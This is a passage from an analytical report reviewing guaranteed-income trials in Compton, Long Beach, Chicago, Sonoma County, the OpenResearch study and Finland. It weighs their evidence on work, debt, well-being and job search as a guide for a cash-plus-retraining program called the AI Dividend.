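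The researchers found no significant effect on their indices of psychological well-being, financial security or food security. The psychological index combined questions about depression, stress, happiness and life satisfaction, and the financial one included whether a household could cover a $400 emergency without borrowing. The estimated effects were all between 0.01 and 0.05 standard deviations. The trial was large enough to rule out average improvements of more than about 0.2 standard deviations, but not small ones.

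Balakrishnan and colleagues also report less violence between partners. Since people may not admit to such violence, the researchers asked respondents only how many items on a list applied to them. Some saw a list of three ordinary activities, and others saw the same list with physical violence by a partner added. The difference between the average counts is an estimate of how common violence is. By this estimate, violence was 20 percentage points less common among recipients. But the estimated rate in the control group was only 10 percent, which cannot fall by 20 points, so at least half of the estimated reduction must be noise. Answers to direct questions about violence showed no clear difference.

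### Twice a month or once a quarter

Sara Constantino, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2025) that this was the first American guaranteed income study to test whether the frequency of payments matters. The team expected frequent payments to reduce work more than infrequent ones, because they are more like a paycheck, but found no significant difference in work or income.

| Effect compared with the control group | Paid twice a month | Paid quarterly |
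|---|---|---|
| Monthly income apart from the payments | −$375 | −$287 |
| Share working | −3 points | −6 points |
| Food security, in standard deviations | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Credit card debt | −$1,074 | +$214 |
| Value of cars and trucks | +$4,284 | −$3,087 |

Of the main outcomes chosen in advance, only food security differed between the two schedules, and only by a looser standard than the usual 95 percent confidence level. The difference in credit card debt also fell just short of the usual standard. The difference in the value of cars met it, but was one of many secondary comparisons. The researchers attribute the debt and car differences to small, regular sums lining up with monthly card bills and car loan installments. Households paid twice a month also had less in cash and retirement accounts, so they may have used savings for a down payment.

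Other research that Balakrishnan and colleagues cite also suggests that smaller, more frequent payments help more with everyday expenses. In Chicago, spreading a tax credit for low-income workers over four payments reduced financial stress and food insecurity compared with a single yearly payment. During the pandemic, people who received unemployment benefits on time each week kept up with their debts better than people who got about five weeks' worth at once. Lump sums can help more with larger expenses. Families were better able to clear overdue rent when they received a child tax credit as a lump sum, and in Kenya, where fewer people buy on credit, large payments did more to help households buy durable goods. The AI Dividend pays monthly, which suits regular bills better than a large one-off cost such as a course fee.

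### What F4GI and its critics concluded

While the payments were still going out, Soon-Shiong wrote that F4GI had seen "first-hand" how they benefited employment, health and the strength of communities. One mother with a chronic illness could afford her medication, and another woman could pay her bills and work on finishing her degree. Such stories may well be true even though the trial found no average gain in employment or psychological well-being. Soon-Shiong also cited a Jain Family Institute projection that the Pledge would close 70 percent of the racial wealth gap for the average participating family, but the trial found no significant change in net assets.

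After the results came out, Soon-Shiong wrote a policy paper with Jack Landry of the Jain Family Institute and Eli Berk-Rauch of F4GI, who is now research lead for the AI Dividend. They used the trial to argue for a larger, more widely available federal child tax credit. The summary in the institute's *New Publication from the Compton Pledge* gives three recommendations, but the evidence for each is weaker than it sounds.

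They recommend letting families take the credit in monthly installments. The results on food and credit card debt give this some support, but the Compton study compared two payments a month with four a year, not with the single yearly payment that most families get.

They also recommend extending the credit to more families. They answer the objection that this would discourage single mothers from working by saying that single mothers in Compton worked more and earned an additional $317 a month. That figure is the effect on household income apart from the payments, and it is not statistically significant, with an interval from about $130 less to $760 more. As Landry had pointed out a year earlier, flat payments like the Pledge's cannot settle the main dispute over the 2021 credit.

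Finally, they recommend a more generous credit, because households that received both the credit and the Pledge worked more. Among respondents with jobs, these recipients did work about five hours a week more than controls. When respondents without jobs are included, the increase was 2.4 hours and not statistically significant. Recipients' household income apart from the payments was $332 lower than controls', almost the same difference as in the full sample.

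Critics of guaranteed income focused on different results. In *Compton*, an opinion piece from the free-market think tank Pacific Research Institute, Fleming (2025) emphasizes that the money reduced work for some recipients and argues that cities have learned the wrong lessons. The drop among people with little or no work supports the first point, but it is a subgroup result and needs the same caution as F4GI's argument about single mothers.

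## The Long Beach Pledge and F4GI's other programs

The Compton Pledge paid people for two years, twice the longest term the AI Dividend has offered. F4GI's program in Long Beach, California, is a closer match because it paid families $500 a month for 12 months. Its evaluators followed up with the families about two months after the last payment, so the results also provide evidence about what happens when a one-year program ends.

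The Long Beach Pledge paid 450 families in two phases, according to the City of Long Beach's *Special Reports & Publications*. Phase 1 ran from spring 2023 to spring 2024 and paid 250 families in a single ZIP code. These families had to have children under 18, a single earner and an income no higher than the federal poverty line. Phase 2 began in March 2024 and paid 200 families in five other ZIP codes. It kept the income limit and dropped the single-earner rule.

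F4GI took the applications, checked them, ran the lottery and sent the money. New recipients also went through benefits screening and counseling, and Soon-Shiong lists financial counseling among the services that came with the payments. The program therefore offered slightly more than cash, but far less than the AI Dividend, with its daily meetings and mentors.

### Phase 1: better food, less debt and less worry

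A team at California State University, Long Beach, evaluated the program under a contract with the city, studying only single parents. For phase 1, *Long Beach Pledge* (Mileva, Woodward and Zentgraf, 2024) compared 184 parents in the treatment group with 79 in the control group. The control group was probably small because few families had applied. F4GI even moved some control families into the program to fill its places, but none were single parents, so this did not affect the comparison.

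The team surveyed both groups in April 2023, before anyone knew who had won the lottery, again in November after six payments, and finally in July 2024. The response rates were 56, 63 and 51 percent, or about 130 to 170 people each time. The team also analyzed interviews with 38 recipients from halfway through the program and spoke to 21 of them again after the payments ended.

Families spent the money mainly on food, rent, utilities and overdue bills. *Long Beach Guaranteed Income Pilot Project Mid-Program Evaluation Report* (Mileva, Steimetz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 7 percent of recipients said in November that their household often did not have enough food, compared with 18 percent of controls. (The cover date, April 2023, must be a misprint, since the survey came later.) About 28 percent of recipients worried often or almost always about the quality of their food, compared with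 48 percent of controls. But similar shares of both groups had cut or skipped meals.

The results on debt were also mixed. Recipients were three times as likely as controls to say that their debt had fallen, but the share with a car loan was 17 percentage points higher among recipients, and the share with a cash advance, such as a payday loan, was 12 points higher. The evaluators suggest that some recipients had bought cars, but they could not explain the payday loans.

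Recipients worried less about rent and homelessness, but the differences in missed rent and eviction threats were not significant. Compton's recipients likewise felt safer in their homes but were no less behind on rent.

Among recipients, 2.5 percent rated their health as poor, compared with 11.4 percent of controls. About a tenth of recipients said they worried too much nearly every day, compared with a quarter of controls. The figures for stress are less certain. In the mid-program report, 37 percent of recipients and 55 percent of controls were often or almost always stressed, but the final report gives 42.5 percent for controls in the same survey and does not explain the change.

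The evaluators found no significant difference between recipients and controls in the share working, their hours or their job search. Nine percent of recipients and no controls were "very satisfied" with their employment situation, but by July 2024 recipients were slightly less satisfied than controls.

### Two months after the last payment

Some of the gains had shrunk by the final survey.

| Recipients compared with controls, phase 1 | After six payments | Two months after the end |
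|---|---|---|
| Said their debt had fallen | +18 points | +7 points* |
| Worried "almost always" about rent or utilities | −19 points | −12 points |
| Worried about becoming homeless | −17 points | −7 points* |
| Had high-speed internet at home | +14 points | +22 points |

*\*Not statistically significant.*

The difference in overall health had disappeared, along with most of the differences in how parents rated their children's well-being. During the program, recipients were less likely than controls to feel too tired to engage with their children, but afterward they were more likely to. Other benefits lasted. Seventeen percent of recipients reported a lot of physical pain or more, compared with 40 percent of controls, and 45 percent had cut the size of their meals in the past six months, compared with 67 percent. Those six months included the last few payments, so the answers about meals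 partly cover the time when recipients were still being paid.

Mileva and colleagues conclude that one year is "not enough to help most families achieve lasting economic security." The interviews support this conclusion. One mother of four had used the payments to catch up on what she owed and was back in debt by the summer. Another recipient said her anxiety rose as the last payment approached. Phase 2 interviews, a year later, were similar. Two mothers had had their gas shut off since the payments stopped, and another was borrowing $200 to $300 a month from a friend to cover her bills.

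The survey figures are weaker evidence of a decline than they look. The surveys had so few respondents that the 95 percent interval around the seven-point difference in debt runs from roughly −7 to +21 points, so the gain may not have shrunk at all. One survey's questions also covered only the previous six months, while the other's covered the whole time since the payments began.

The evaluators treat the fading benefits as further evidence that the program worked. This is somewhat reasonable, because gains that appear and disappear with the payments are probably related to them. But chance could also explain some of the fading. If researchers pick out the largest differences in one survey, and some of those are due to chance, the same differences will usually be smaller in the next.

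Longer programs may leave people better off after they end, but the evidence is limited. Alameda County, California, paid $1,000 a month for two years to young adults who had left foster care. Chapin Hall's *2 Steps Forward, 1 Step Back* reports that some were doing worse after the payments stopped, but still better than before the program. This is a before-and-after comparison, and people that age may well become more settled without any payments.

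### Phase 2 repeated only some of the results

A second lottery in the same city is a useful check on the first because the operator, payment and evaluators were the same. *Long Beach Pledge* (Mileva, Woodward and Zentgraf, 2025) compares 170 single parents in the treatment group with 249 in the control group. Response rates were lower than in phase 1, at 41, 46 and 46 percent, but the control group was much larger.

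The result on debt was almost the same. After six payments, 27 percent of recipients and 7 percent of controls said their debt had fallen. Two months after the payments ended, the figures were 17 and 11 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. A similar pilot in Fresno County, California, had a similar result on debt. *Fresno EOC pushes to expand guaranteed income after year of success* (Camarillo, 2025) reports that the pilot paid 150 families $500 a month for a year. Debt is the only result described as statistically significant in the summary of Fresno EOC's *Advancing Fresno County Guaranteed Income Evaluation Findings* (2025).

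Recipients in Long Beach again reported better mental health than the control group, and this time the difference outlasted the payments. Two months after the payments ended, the share of recipients who felt depressed or hopeless most of the time was 17 percentage points lower than in the control group, and the share who were almost always highly stressed was 15 points lower. Before the program, recipients had reported more hopelessness, anxiety and worry than the control group, which makes the later difference more convincing.

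Phase 2 did not reproduce the significant gains in food security, housing security or internet access. Recipients reported better physical health and less medical debt, but they had been better off on both measures before the first payment. Recipients were more likely than controls to have a payday loan in phase 1 but less likely in phase 2.

The same thing happened with moving. Phase 1 recipients were less likely than controls to have moved recently, which the evaluators took as a sign of stable housing. Phase 2 recipients were more likely to have moved, and the evaluators suggested that the money had helped them do so. Either reading could be right, and a few recipients did use the money for a deposit on a better apartment. But if both results count in the program's favor, the question about moving can't be used to test whether the program improved housing.

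Phase 2 showed less benefit than phase 1, and the simplest explanation is that some of the phase 1 results were due to chance. *Long Beach Guaranteed Income Pilot Project Mid-Program Evaluation Report* (Mileva, Steimetz and colleagues, 2025) points out that phase 2 families started with less work, less income and more debt. More of the $500 may therefore have gone to arrears, leaving less for food and rent. This is plausible, but the same report calls the spending patterns in the two phases "strikingly similar," and about a quarter of recipients in each phase said they had used some of the money to pay off debt. The final report adds that families used the money in so many different ways that averages could miss the benefits, but that was just as true in phase 1, where the average difference in food security was significant.

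### Does guaranteed income "work"?

The phase 1 report says that "guaranteed income works," meaning that it improves food and housing security and the health of parents and children, and helps reduce debt. Each survey covered about 150 people, which is a small sample for such a strong conclusion.

The control group is the main weakness. Only 44 controls answered the November survey, so each accounted for more than two percentage points. The 9 percent who said their debt had fallen were four people, and the 11 percent in poor health were five. A few different answers, or a few more replies from the 35 controls who did not respond, could have changed several findings.

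The surveys also asked about many topics, from dental care to school meals, and the evaluators did not adjust for the number of outcomes in their preliminary reports. In the phase 2 mid-program report, they warn that their significant results might be "false positives," but they also summarize the findings as "robust evidence" of positive impacts.

People who answered the surveys may also have differed from those who did not. In phase 2, members of the treatment group had about twice the odds of skipping the first survey and then completing the second, perhaps because they were grateful for the money. When the evaluators looked only at the 136 people who had answered both surveys, the difference in debt remained and the differences in mental health grew. This supports the two results that appear in both phases. The $500 a month seems to have helped these families pay down debts and eased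 the strain on parents while it lasted. The broader claims about food, housing and physical health need better evidence.

The evaluators have planned a stronger analysis. *Long Beach Pledge Study Pre-Analysis Plan* (Mileva, Woodward and Zentgraf) proposes to pool both phases, combine the many survey questions into eight main indices and correct for testing several indices. The plan counts 735 households, 53 more than the two final reports combined, because it lists more phase 2 controls. The evaluators registered the trial only in June 2025 (Mileva, Woodward and Zentgraf 2025, *Long Beach Pledge Study*), nine months after the phase 1 report, so they already knew which outcomes had looked promising. The city expected the combined report by the end of 2025 but does not appear to have published it.

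### What "no significant effect on employment" means here

Neither phase found a significant effect on employment. The phase 1 report correctly says it is unknown whether the program affected employment, but the same sentence says it is "clear" that the payments did not discourage work, which does not follow from the data.

If exactly half of the recipients and half of the controls in the November survey had jobs, the estimated effect would be zero, but the 95 percent interval would run from about −17 to +17 percentage points. In Phase 2, the interval would be slightly narrower, at about 14 points in either direction. Even if the payments had led one recipient in ten to stop working, or helped one in ten to start, the evaluators would probably have reported no significant difference. A fall of five points, as estimated in Compton, would be very hard to detect.

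The evidence that cash improved people's jobs is no stronger. In the final phase 1 survey, 3.2 percent of recipients and no controls said their employment income had risen "significantly," a difference the evaluators call statistically significant. The percentages in the report suggest that this was three of about 94 recipients and none of about 40 controls. If the payments had no effect and three people in the whole sample reported such a rise, all three would be recipients about a third of the time.

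About a quarter of the phase 1 interviewees had found new jobs since applying, but the team interviewed no controls, so nobody knows how many would have found them anyway. One mother who had found a better job had spent some of the money on a nursing assistant's license, a real estate license test and work clothes. In phase 2, several parents paid for textbooks or college fees. The AI Dividend's organizers have expenses like these in mind when they combine cash with retraining. But recipients in Long Beach were no more likely than controls to be in a vocational program. In phase 1, an estimated 15 percent of recipients were in one, compared with 23 percent of controls, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

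Nearly three quarters of the parents interviewed in phase 2 had no regular work, which makes them more similar to the AI Dividend's recipients than the phase 1 parents are. But many had very young children, a disability or a disabled child, so replacing a lost job was often not their main problem.

### Chicago and Sonoma County

Fund for Guaranteed Income's *Form 990* (2024), a tax filing, lists two more programs that F4GI supported. The Chicago Future Fund, run by the nonprofit Equity and Transformation, pays people who have been in prison. Its first round gave 30 people $500 a month for 18 months, according to City Bureau's *Guaranteed Income Offers Formerly Incarcerated People a Glimpse of Stability*. The second gave 100 people $500 a month from March 2023 to February 2024, the same one-year length as the Long Beach program.

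The published findings on the second round are favorable. In a six-month evaluation summarized by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2024), fewer participants were late with their bills or had recently been homeless, and monthly earnings rose. The researcher also reported that participants were no less motivated to work. Citizen Newspaper Group's *EAT Chicago Releases New Report on Guaranteed Income* (2025), a press release on the final report, also reports savings, lower debts and "modest wage improvements." Neither account mentions a control group, so some of these gains might have come without the payments. The researcher who did the six-month evaluation also worked with the organization that ran the program.

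The Pathway to Income Equity, in Sonoma County, California, was larger and lasted longer. It paid 305 families $500 a month for two years, according to NorthBay biz's *Guaranteed Income Pilot Program Begins Monthly Payments to Sonoma County Families*. First 5 Sonoma County, an agency for young children, ran it with F4GI. Families had to be expecting a baby or have a child aged five or under, have an income below 185 percent of the poverty line, and have lost income or stable housing in the pandemic, according to the agency's flyer for applicants, *Pathway to Income Equity*.

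Organizers picked the families at random from 2,383 eligible applicants, according to Sonoma Sun's *Sonoma County pilot program begins $500 monthly payments to 305 families*. The more than 2,000 families not chosen could have served as a control group, about 26 times as many as Long Beach had in phase 1. No evaluation of the program appears to have come out.

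## The OpenResearch study: $1,000 a month for three years

From November 2020 to October 2023, the OpenResearch study gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. The larger payment equals the AI Dividend's full rate, while F4GI's earlier programs paid $300 to $600 a month. On average, those who received $1,000 worked a little less than the control group and spent slightly longer out of work, and their jobs were no better.

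### Altman's question

OpenResearch is the nonprofit of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who offered in 2016 to fund an experiment with basic income. *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (Ludden, 2024) describes the blog post in which he explained why. He expected technology to eliminate jobs while making other people very rich, and thought the country would probably need some kind of national payment. He wanted to know whether people with a regular check would "sit around and play video games" or create new things.

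Corinth and Mayhew confirm that Altman helped pay for the trial. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) thank the National Science Foundation and private donors in the main paper, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, but do not name the donors or mention whether OpenAI was one of them. Two of the six researchers work at OpenResearch and the other four at universities. Altman has since become less enthusiastic about universal basic income, as Business Insider reported.

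### Who took part, and why the control group got $50

Participants had to be 21 to 40 years old and have a 2019 household income of no more than three times the federal poverty line. The organizers excluded people who received federal disability benefits or lived in subsidized housing, since the payments might have made them lose that help. The average household income was about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by 40 percent. About two thirds of the participants were women, 57 percent had children at home and a fifth had a bachelor's degree.

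Most participants (87 percent) answered a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. Nearly all the others saw an advertisement in an app for checking food-stamp balances. Everyone received $50 a month and answered surveys for a while before a lottery decided who would get $1,000 a month, so people who quickly lost interest could drop out before the trial began. Everyone who won the lottery took the money, whereas a tenth of the winners in the Compton experiment never collected theirs.

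The $50 gave the control group a reason to stay in touch, and it worked. 97 percent of participants answered the main survey after 18 months and 96 percent after 30 months, compared with only 51 percent in Compton. Because the control group was paid, the trial measures the effect of an extra $950 a month rather than $1,000, but this is a minor drawback given such complete data.

The researchers also used the earnings reports that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies every quarter. Most participants agreed to let the researchers see their reports. Pathways to Work, a federal database that reviews studies of employment programs, rates the trial's quality as high.

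### Work, income and leisure

The January 2026 revision of the paper combines results from about 18 and 30 months after payments began, giving the later results more weight. The intervals here are calculated from the revision's standard errors.

| | Control group | Effect of the payments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share working | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
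| Own wages and salary, per year | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,300 to +$200 |
| Household income, per year | $48,200 | −$4,300 | −$6,300 to −$2,300 |

*Income excludes the payments. Hours count people without jobs as zero.*

As in Compton, incomes rose in both groups during the trial, but less among recipients. The researchers' preferred estimate is that recipients' own income, including wages, self-employment and other income, was $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. They give no interval for this total. They think the household figure in the table is too large because it comes from a single survey question, so they scale it down to about $3,200. By that estimate, households had 28 cents less of other income for every extra dollar they received. In Compton, lower income offset about four fifths of the average payment.

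Most of the reduction in hours came from recipients having no job, rather than from employed recipients working shorter weeks. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that many low-paid jobs offer little choice over hours.

Participants also used a phone app to record how they spent sample days. In these diaries, recipients worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week, and leisure increased more than any other use of time. In the figures the researchers compared with forecasts, recipients spent 0.9 more hours a week on leisure with other people and 0.5 more hours on leisure alone. Neither increase was statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement.

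The effect on work grew over time. Pathways to Work reports that, in the state records, the share of recipients with a job was 3.7 points below the control group's after 18 months and 7.0 points below after 30. The gap narrowed toward the end of the program and was no longer significant after the payments stopped. The clear reductions in work came in the second and third years, after even the AI Dividend's longest term would have ended. A one-year program may therefore have a smaller effect on employment than the averages in the table suggest.

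### Why the employment estimate doubled

Vivalt and colleagues first estimated, in July 2024, that the payments had reduced the share of recipients working by 2.0 percentage points and individual income by $1,500 a year. A September 2025 revision raised these estimates to 3.9 points and $1,800, and the current version gives 4.1 points and $1,800. People who cite the study often use an older version. The libertarian magazine Reason (2024) gives the two-point figure, and *Guaranteed Failure*, a Foundation for Government Accountability paper calling for states to ban guaranteed income, gives 3.9.

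The change is mainly because the later versions combine the surveys with the state records. In the current version, the surveys alone still show a fall of only 2.3 points (interval −4.7 to +0.1), while the records alone show a fall of 6.6 points (−10.5 to −2.7). The headline estimate uses records for people the researchers could match and survey answers for those who did not agree to share their records.

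Neither the official records nor the surveys are clearly more reliable. The records miss some freelance and gig work, so they would exaggerate the effect if recipients had moved into such work, but the surveys show no sign that they did. But people may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they have stopped working. Vivalt and colleagues note that recipients came to value work more and to think worse of people who do not work, which could have made them less candid. The researchers had planned from the start to prefer official records where available, so they did not switch to the larger estimate after seeing it. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size could be anywhere from about one to seven points.

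### Looking for a job with $1,000 a month

For people who are out of work, the results on job search are more informative than the average effect on employment.

| | Control group | Effect of the payments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time out of work, in months | 7.8 | +0.8 | +0.1 to +1.4 |
| Applications sent in three months | 5.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Lowest hourly wage job seekers would accept | $18.30 | −$0.29 | −$1.27 to +$0.69 |
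| Hourly pay of those with jobs | $17.26 | −$0.13 | −$0.84 to +$0.58 |

Periods without work lasted, on average, a little over three weeks longer among recipients (the 2024 version put the increase at 1.1 months). This average covers nearly all participants and appears to count people who were never out of work as zero. If so, the increase for people who did lose a job was more than three weeks.

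Vivalt and colleagues consider this effect small compared with what research on longer unemployment benefits would predict. One likely reason is that people lose unemployment benefits when they take a job, while the OpenResearch payments continued regardless.

#### Search effort and selectivity

In the control group, 60 percent had searched for a job in the previous three months. The share was six percentage points higher among recipients, who were also four points more likely to have applied for a job. Some of this is probably because more recipients were without a job, and because recipients began preparing for the payments to end. The researchers had asked economists and other forecasters to predict the results, and on average the forecasters expected recipients to search less.

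More recipients applied for jobs, but they sent fewer applications on average, and the diaries show no change in time spent searching. The drop in applications is no longer statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

Fewer applications could mean that recipients made less effort or that they were choosier, but the evidence that they were choosier is weak. They applied for jobs with about the same average pay as controls did. They were no less willing to take any job, and did not demand higher wages. Seventy percent of job seekers in the control group said they would only take interesting or meaningful work, and the share was six percentage points higher among recipients. That fits with cash letting people wait for better work, but with so many questions about job search, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

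The payments also seem to have made people more mobile. About 12 percent of the control group had moved to a different labor market since the study began, and the share was 1.8 percentage points higher among recipients. The places where recipients lived did not offer noticeably better pay or employment.

#### Job quality

Vivalt and colleagues tested the hope that paying people while they search for work leads them to better jobs. Across 35 measures, including pay, benefits, training, stability and treatment by supervisors, they found no improvement on average. Their interval rules out a rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. The forecasters had expected a rise of about 90 cents.

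Large career gains were rare, but Ludden reports that one woman used the security of the payments to take a lower-paid job with room to advance and later earned close to six figures.

The average covers everyone with a job, including people who never changed employers, so it could hide a benefit to those who were searching. If the payments had helped one in five employed recipients find a job paying $2 an hour more, average pay would have risen by 40 cents an hour, an increase the trial cannot rule out. Settling this would require a separate analysis of people who found new jobs during the trial, and even that would be flawed because the payments affected who took a job.

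The researchers also found no reduction in barriers to employment. This is weak evidence against the argument that cash pays for the car repair or childcare that a job seeker needs. The main questions were about whether people had missed work in the past month because of illness or a lack of childcare or transport, which doesn't apply to people without a job. Only 2 or 3 percent of controls had missed work for lack of childcare or transport, so there was also little room for improvement.

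#### Education and training

The AI Dividend's organizers want their payments to give people time to retrain. In the OpenResearch trial, about 15 percent of the control group enrolled in college or another program after high school, and the payments did not significantly change enrollment or the number of people who completed a degree. About 3 percent of the control group planned to get job training, and the share was about one percentage point higher among recipients.

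| Effect by age at the start | Under 30 | 30 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Share working | −5 points | +1 point |
| Hours worked per week | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Hours of school per week | +0.6 | −0.5 |

*Figures for work come from the surveys alone.*

Younger recipients cut back most on work, by about two hours a week, and may have spent about half an hour more a week in school. This suggests that some of them replaced some work with school, but that can explain only part of the drop in work. Once the researchers adjust for the number of comparisons they made, the education estimates for both age groups could be due to chance.

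The results give little reason to think that $1,000 a month alone will lead many people to retrain. Cash with training might still work, since OpenResearch's recipients had no mentors, classes or projects and were not chosen because they needed new skills.

#### Starting a business

Altman had wondered whether people would create new things. Recipients were four percentage points more likely than controls to have an idea for a business, on a base of 58 percent, and were more willing to take financial risks, but they were no more likely to have started a business. The effect on business activity appears to have grown over time, and Ludden reports that some participants, most of them Black, took steps toward starting a business in the third year. The businesses were small. One participant printed T-shirts, and another bought a vending machine for an apartment block.

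### Participants who had no job at the start

When the trial began, 42 percent of participants did not have a job. This group is the closest to the AI Dividend's recipients, but Vivalt and colleagues publish no separate results for it. They divide the sample by other characteristics, including age, sex, education, income, state and whether there were children at home.

This is a pity, because the subgroup contains about 420 recipients and 830 controls. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as the 13-point fall among people with little or no work in Compton, or to show that the Compton result was probably a fluke.

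Participants' income at the start of the study is a poor substitute for whether they had a job. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that the payments reduced income more among people above the poverty line than below it, which might suggest a smaller effect on people without jobs. But the result depends on how income is measured. Household income fell more in the better-off group, while participants' own income in the poorer group fell more by one survey measure and rose slightly by another.

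The results by education may be more useful for predicting what laid-off tech workers would do. Among participants without a bachelor's degree, the payments reduced the share working by about four percentage points and hours by 2.1 a week. Graduates barely changed how much they worked, but they made up only a fifth of the sample. The confidence interval for the change in their weekly hours runs from about 2.4 fewer to 2.0 more, so their hours could have fallen as much as those of participants without a degree.

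### Partners worked less too

A recipient's partner can also afford to work less. Recipients and their partners together worked 2.5 fewer hours a week than controls and their partners, with an interval from about 1.0 to 4.0 hours. Recipients themselves worked 1.3 fewer hours, so about half of the total reduction came from partners. Only a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, so the average reduction per partner was probably larger than the remaining 1.2 hours.

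The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it is no longer statistically significant when they correct for all the outcomes they tested. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers*, a later talk on the same trial, similarly reports that recipients' partners were about four points less likely to have a job. Its abstract also reports that recipients in relationships trusted their partners less and were less likely to say they were happy together. The payments did not break up households, and some signs of violence between partners declined, particularly for women.

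Measuring only the recipient's employment will therefore miss part of the effect. The extra time may be valuable to the family, for instance if a partner had been working two jobs to make up for a layoff.

### Gains that faded after the first year

In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than controls and reported less stress, better mental health and better food security. By the second year these gains had largely disappeared, although the payments continued. Recipients' views of their own finances followed the same pattern.

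The researchers are not sure why. People may have got used to having more money. Ludden adds that the money sometimes led to new expenses, as when a recipient bought a car that later broke down. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when a dependable check may have been especially reassuring.

The payments did not improve physical health in any year, even by laboratory measures. Recipients were about four percentage points more likely than controls to report a disability, possibly because they saw doctors more often and received more diagnoses. Alternatively, some people who had stopped working may have come to think of themselves as disabled. The difference was no longer significant in the last main survey.

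The organizers of a program that lasts six to 12 months would be surveying recipients during the period when OpenResearch's participants felt best. Vivalt and colleagues acknowledge that they might have reached different conclusions about well-being if they had stopped after a year. But temporary relief may be all that someone needs to get through a layoff, and a program for that purpose need not make people permanently happier.

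### Where the money went

Recipients spent $284 a month more than controls (interval about $190 to $380), whereas in Compton recipients spent less than controls. The largest part of the increase, $133, went on everyday goods and services such as food, transport and utilities. Recipients also spent $32 more on housing and $44 more on a category that combines education, health care and spending on children, so very little of the increase can have gone on course fees.

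The payments, which totaled $36,000 over three years, hardly changed recipients' net worth. Their assets rose by up to about $2,000 compared with controls, but so did their debts.

Higher spending accounts for about 30 percent of the extra money, and lower household income for another 28 percent. That leaves over 40 percent unexplained. Vivalt and colleagues think most of it went on purchases that people forgot to report, since household surveys routinely miss a good deal of spending. Correcting for typical underreporting reduces the unexplained share to about a quarter. This explanation is plausible, but nobody knows exactly what happened to a large part of the money.

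### A cost, or a choice

Critics treat the reduction in work as the main result. Reason reports that Vivalt herself called the fall in household income "a pretty substantial effect," and stresses that recipients did not find better jobs in exchange. The Foundation for Government Accountability wrongly claims that the payments had no effect or did harm in every category. Recipients consumed more, had more free time and for a while felt better.

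Supporters argue that people put the time to good use. Economic Security Project's *Addressing Misconceptions in 2024 Guaranteed Income Research* attributes the reduction in work to parents caring for their children and young people studying. The advocacy group notes that single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week, and cites interviews in which they described being more active in caring for their children. Ludden tells of a single father who cut his restaurant hours as soon as he heard about the payments, so that he could be with his four-year-old son. But the diaries show no change in childcare time among participants with children, and the evidence on study is weak. (The single parents' response also conflicts with F4GI's favorite result from Compton, where single mothers worked more.)

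Supporters do not need to show that the time was productive. Vivalt and colleagues argue that people who give up income for free time reveal how much they value it. By this reasoning, a recipient who works less and rests more has benefited, just like one who buys a better car. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, also objects to the expectation that cash should "pay for itself," a standard he says people rarely apply to other social programs. In his view, the case for cash is that it protects people from the unstable incomes of low-wage work.

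The reduction in work also costs taxpayers little. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the government loses about $40 in tax for each $1,000 paid out. The recipients themselves would have kept most of the lost earnings.

This defense works less well for the AI Dividend, whose stated goal is for participants to find another job, so a longer spell out of work counts against the program unless it leads to something better. It also matters whether people later regret the choice. The trial's published results cover too short a period after the payments ended to show whether time away from work damaged anyone's career.

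Economist Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, prefers to pay people for working. In Ludden's article, he imagines someone who loses a $40,000 job to automation and can find only one that pays $25,000. The government would make up the other $15,000, but only if the person took the job. Such a payment would encourage people to return to work quickly, which the OpenResearch payments did not. It would not help someone who cannot get a job offer, which is the problem Grey and many other AI Dividend recipients describe.

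### How much the pandemic explains

Fear of infection cannot explain most of the results, although the payments began during the pandemic and some early recipients may have stayed out of work to avoid getting sick. The researchers gave 70 percent of the weight in their main estimates to the survey from spring and summer 2023, long after vaccines had become available, and the effect on work was larger then than a year earlier. The emphasis on 2023 data also makes the trial a better guide to ordinary conditions than Compton, where the main survey ended in 2022.

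The strong job market is harder to rule out as a reason people worked less. Wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly, and people who believe they can easily find another job have less reason to keep the one they have. In the surveys, the share of people working fell by about four percentage points in Texas, where employment was growing faster, and by about one in Illinois. But Texas also had lower living costs and less generous public benefits, and the researchers cannot tell which of these differences mattered.

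If a strong job market did increase the effect, the same payments would reduce employment less among people who rarely receive job offers. A recipient who sends hundreds of applications and gets two interviews has few jobs to turn down. But turning down an offer could harm that person far more than it would have harmed someone in Dallas in 2022.

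## Finland's experiment with unemployed people

The American trials provide little evidence about people who were out of work when the payments began. OpenResearch published no separate results for them, and the Compton finding comes from about 500 survey respondents. In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid a basic income of €560 a month (about $630) to 2,000 people who were on unemployment benefits at the start, and they kept it if they found a job. In the first year they worked about as much as people on ordinary benefits. But the money mostly replaced benefits they already had, so the experiment was very different from a program that adds $1,000 a month.

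### A compulsory lottery

The government had wanted to include employed people too, but it settled for people on basic unemployment benefits. According to *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021), the tax authority could not change its systems in time, and for political reasons the government did not want to delay.

Finland pays higher benefits (on average €1,371 a month in 2017) to unemployed people who have worked recently and belong to an unemployment fund, a voluntary insurance scheme. Other jobseekers get a flat €697 a month from Kela, the social insurance agency. The experiment covered only people on the flat rate, and about 85 percent of them either lacked a recent work record or had used up their other benefits. On average they had worked 24 days in 2016. A third had only basic schooling, and one in six had a health condition recorded at the employment office.

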